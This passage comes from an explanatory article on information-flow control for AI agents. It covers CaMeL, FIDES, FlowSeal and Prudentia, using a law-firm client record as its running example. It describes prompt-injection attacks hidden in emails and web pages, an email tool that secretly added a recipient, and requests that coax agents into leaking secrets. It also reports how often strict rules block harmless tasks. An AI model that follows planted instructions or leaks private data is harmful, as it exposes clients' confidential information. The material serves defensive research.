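| Keller's record | Trusted | Private |
| Web search results | Untrusted | Public |
| A summary of the record and the results | Untrusted | Private |

The last row follows from the rule that combined data takes the stricter label in each column. If `web_search` accepts only public data, it can't receive Lindner's name from the record, even if the model rewords it.

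A finer version replaces "private" with a list of permitted readers. If a text $z$ draws on documents $x$ and $y$, only people who may read both documents may read $z$:

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

An email tool may then send $z$ to a group of recipients $R$ only if

$$R \subseteq \text{readers}(z).$$

Suppose the lawyer and Anna Brandt can read Keller's record, but a colleague named Max can read only the firm's general memo on mergers. A summary based on both documents could go to Anna but not to Max.

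#### CaMeL

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, applies this idea to agents. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as restricted Python code (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A second model, which has no tools, handles text from outside. The program that runs the plan records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before every tool call.

The model plans its tool calls before it reads any outside text, as it did with Semantic Kernel's old sequential planner. An instruction planted in that text could change the contents of an email but couldn't add a step to the plan.

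The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads during ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in performance as comparatively modest. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of completed tasks at up to 30% for CaMeL and similar systems.

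#### FIDES

Microsoft researchers developed one of those similar systems, FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it keeps risky text away from the main model. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then write a call such as this one:

```
send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)
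```

Code replaces `#read_emails_0` with the stored emails when it runs the call. The model has chosen what to send without reading the emails, so their contents could not influence the choice. If the task needs a summary, a separate model without tools writes one and stores it in another variable.

In the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its rules were off and none when they were on. Such rules are meant to stop attacks like EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email steered an assistant.

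The protection was expensive. This table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Simulated setting | No protection | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across all 97 tasks, the completion rate fell from roughly 82% without protection to 52% with FIDES. That drop of about 30 points is in line with the 30% that Kolluri and colleagues cite. The FIDES paper's summary reports much smaller losses, between 4.5 and 16.2 points, because it compares FIDES with a version of itself whose rules were turned off.

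AgentDojo measures attacks, so these results don't show how much ordinary over-sharing FIDES would prevent. The labels could help prevent over-sharing too, but only if they are correct. The researchers treat the user's message as public by default. In the Keller example, the word "merger" comes from the lawyer's message, so the firm would have to label that message as private.

#### FIDES in Microsoft's framework

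Microsoft has added FIDES to the Python version of Agent Framework as an experimental feature. The Munich firm could restrict its search tool with one setting:

```python
@tool(additional_properties={"max_allowed_confidentiality": "public"})
async def web_search(query: str) -> dict:
    ...
```

Once the assistant has read something labelled private, the framework refuses any search, including a harmless one for "Keller GmbH news". The developer can set the framework to ask the lawyer instead of refusing. A dry-run mode blocks nothing, so a firm can find out how often the rules would interfere before it enforces them.

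By default, a tool result without a label counts as untrusted, which helps guard against attacks, but also as public, which leaves secrets unprotected. If a developer forgot to label the client database, the rule above would allow Keller's record to be sent to the search company.

#### FlowSeal

FlowSeal, from September 2026, deals with outsiders who get an agent to reveal private information through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. For example, an outsider might ask the agent for help with a shared document in a way that leads it to write down a secret. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, found that defences based on instructions often failed against such requests because the model didn't recognise the work as a disclosure.

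FlowSeal checks every outgoing call in code, whether or not the model has detected a risk. It takes ownership labels from sources such as email senders and document permissions. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

Across eight kinds of attack, an agent protected by FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. In one of these attacks, it leaked 0.5%, compared with 52.2% for an agent given a detailed privacy instruction. With FlowSeal, the agent succeeded on 72.4% of harmless requests, close to the 75.9% achieved with the best instruction-based defence. Each run was 37% slower than without protection and cost about two cents more.

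But the harmless requests didn't require any private information. When the researchers tested disclosures the data's owner was willing to approve, FlowSeal completed only 32.7%, compared with 61.0–85.6% for the other defences. The agent often failed to ask the owner for permission. A law firm constantly has to send private information to the right people, so the 32.7% probably matters more to it than the 72.4%.

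The researchers prove that a protected record can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model makes a mistake. The main mistake they found was failing to recognise a paraphrase.

### Do strict rules make agents useless?

The measured losses partly support this objection. An assistant that completes half its tasks isn't much use, and its users would probably switch the protection off.

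But some of the failures are by design. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Better models also fail less often. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, which made fewer mistakes with the variables. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

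Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair because it counts a blocked call as a failure but lets the unprotected agent act without approval. In practice, companies make unprotected agents ask for approval before important actions. An agent that uses labels needs to ask only when a call would break a rule. On AgentDojo, even a basic labelling system cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

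The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items, Prudentia can ask the user once whether the email is trustworthy instead of asking about all ten actions. The researchers counted the requests and assumed a person would approve them, so they didn't test how well people judge them. Fewer requests are still a benefit, because people's attention fades quickly.

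Prudentia doesn't let users declare private data public in the same way, because that decision depends too much on the situation, so a search that used Keller's record would still need its own approval.

The objection is strongest for open-ended work in which each step depends on outside text, and much weaker for the Keller request, where the firm knows in advance that the assistant needs one search, one record and one email.

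### What these methods can't see

These checks all stop working once the recipient has the data. If the firm permits a search for Keller, they can't detect the search company selling its query logs. They also can't identify which AI supplier a document service passes the contract to when the firm permits a question to that service. ArguShield can't recall a value after releasing it. From then on, the firm can rely only on contracts, audits and the recipient's honesty.

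FIDES also assumes that the tools are trustworthy. It would have approved an email to Anna sent through postmark-mcp, because the package added the hidden recipient after the model wrote the call. Similarly, a check in the firm's own application can't stop a hosted search.

Blocking the search also doesn't keep Keller's record from the AI provider. FIDES can hide the record from the main model, but if the task needs a summary, another model has to read it. The firm could run that second model on its own computers.

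Finally, an assistant can reveal something by choosing when to act. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES tracks the data inside a call but not what an observer could infer from the agent making it. Suppose the assistant checks the news only for clients with a pending merger. Each query might contain only a company's name, but a search provider that knew the pattern could work out which clients were about to merge. To hide this, the firm could search for every client every night, as the simple news alert would have done.
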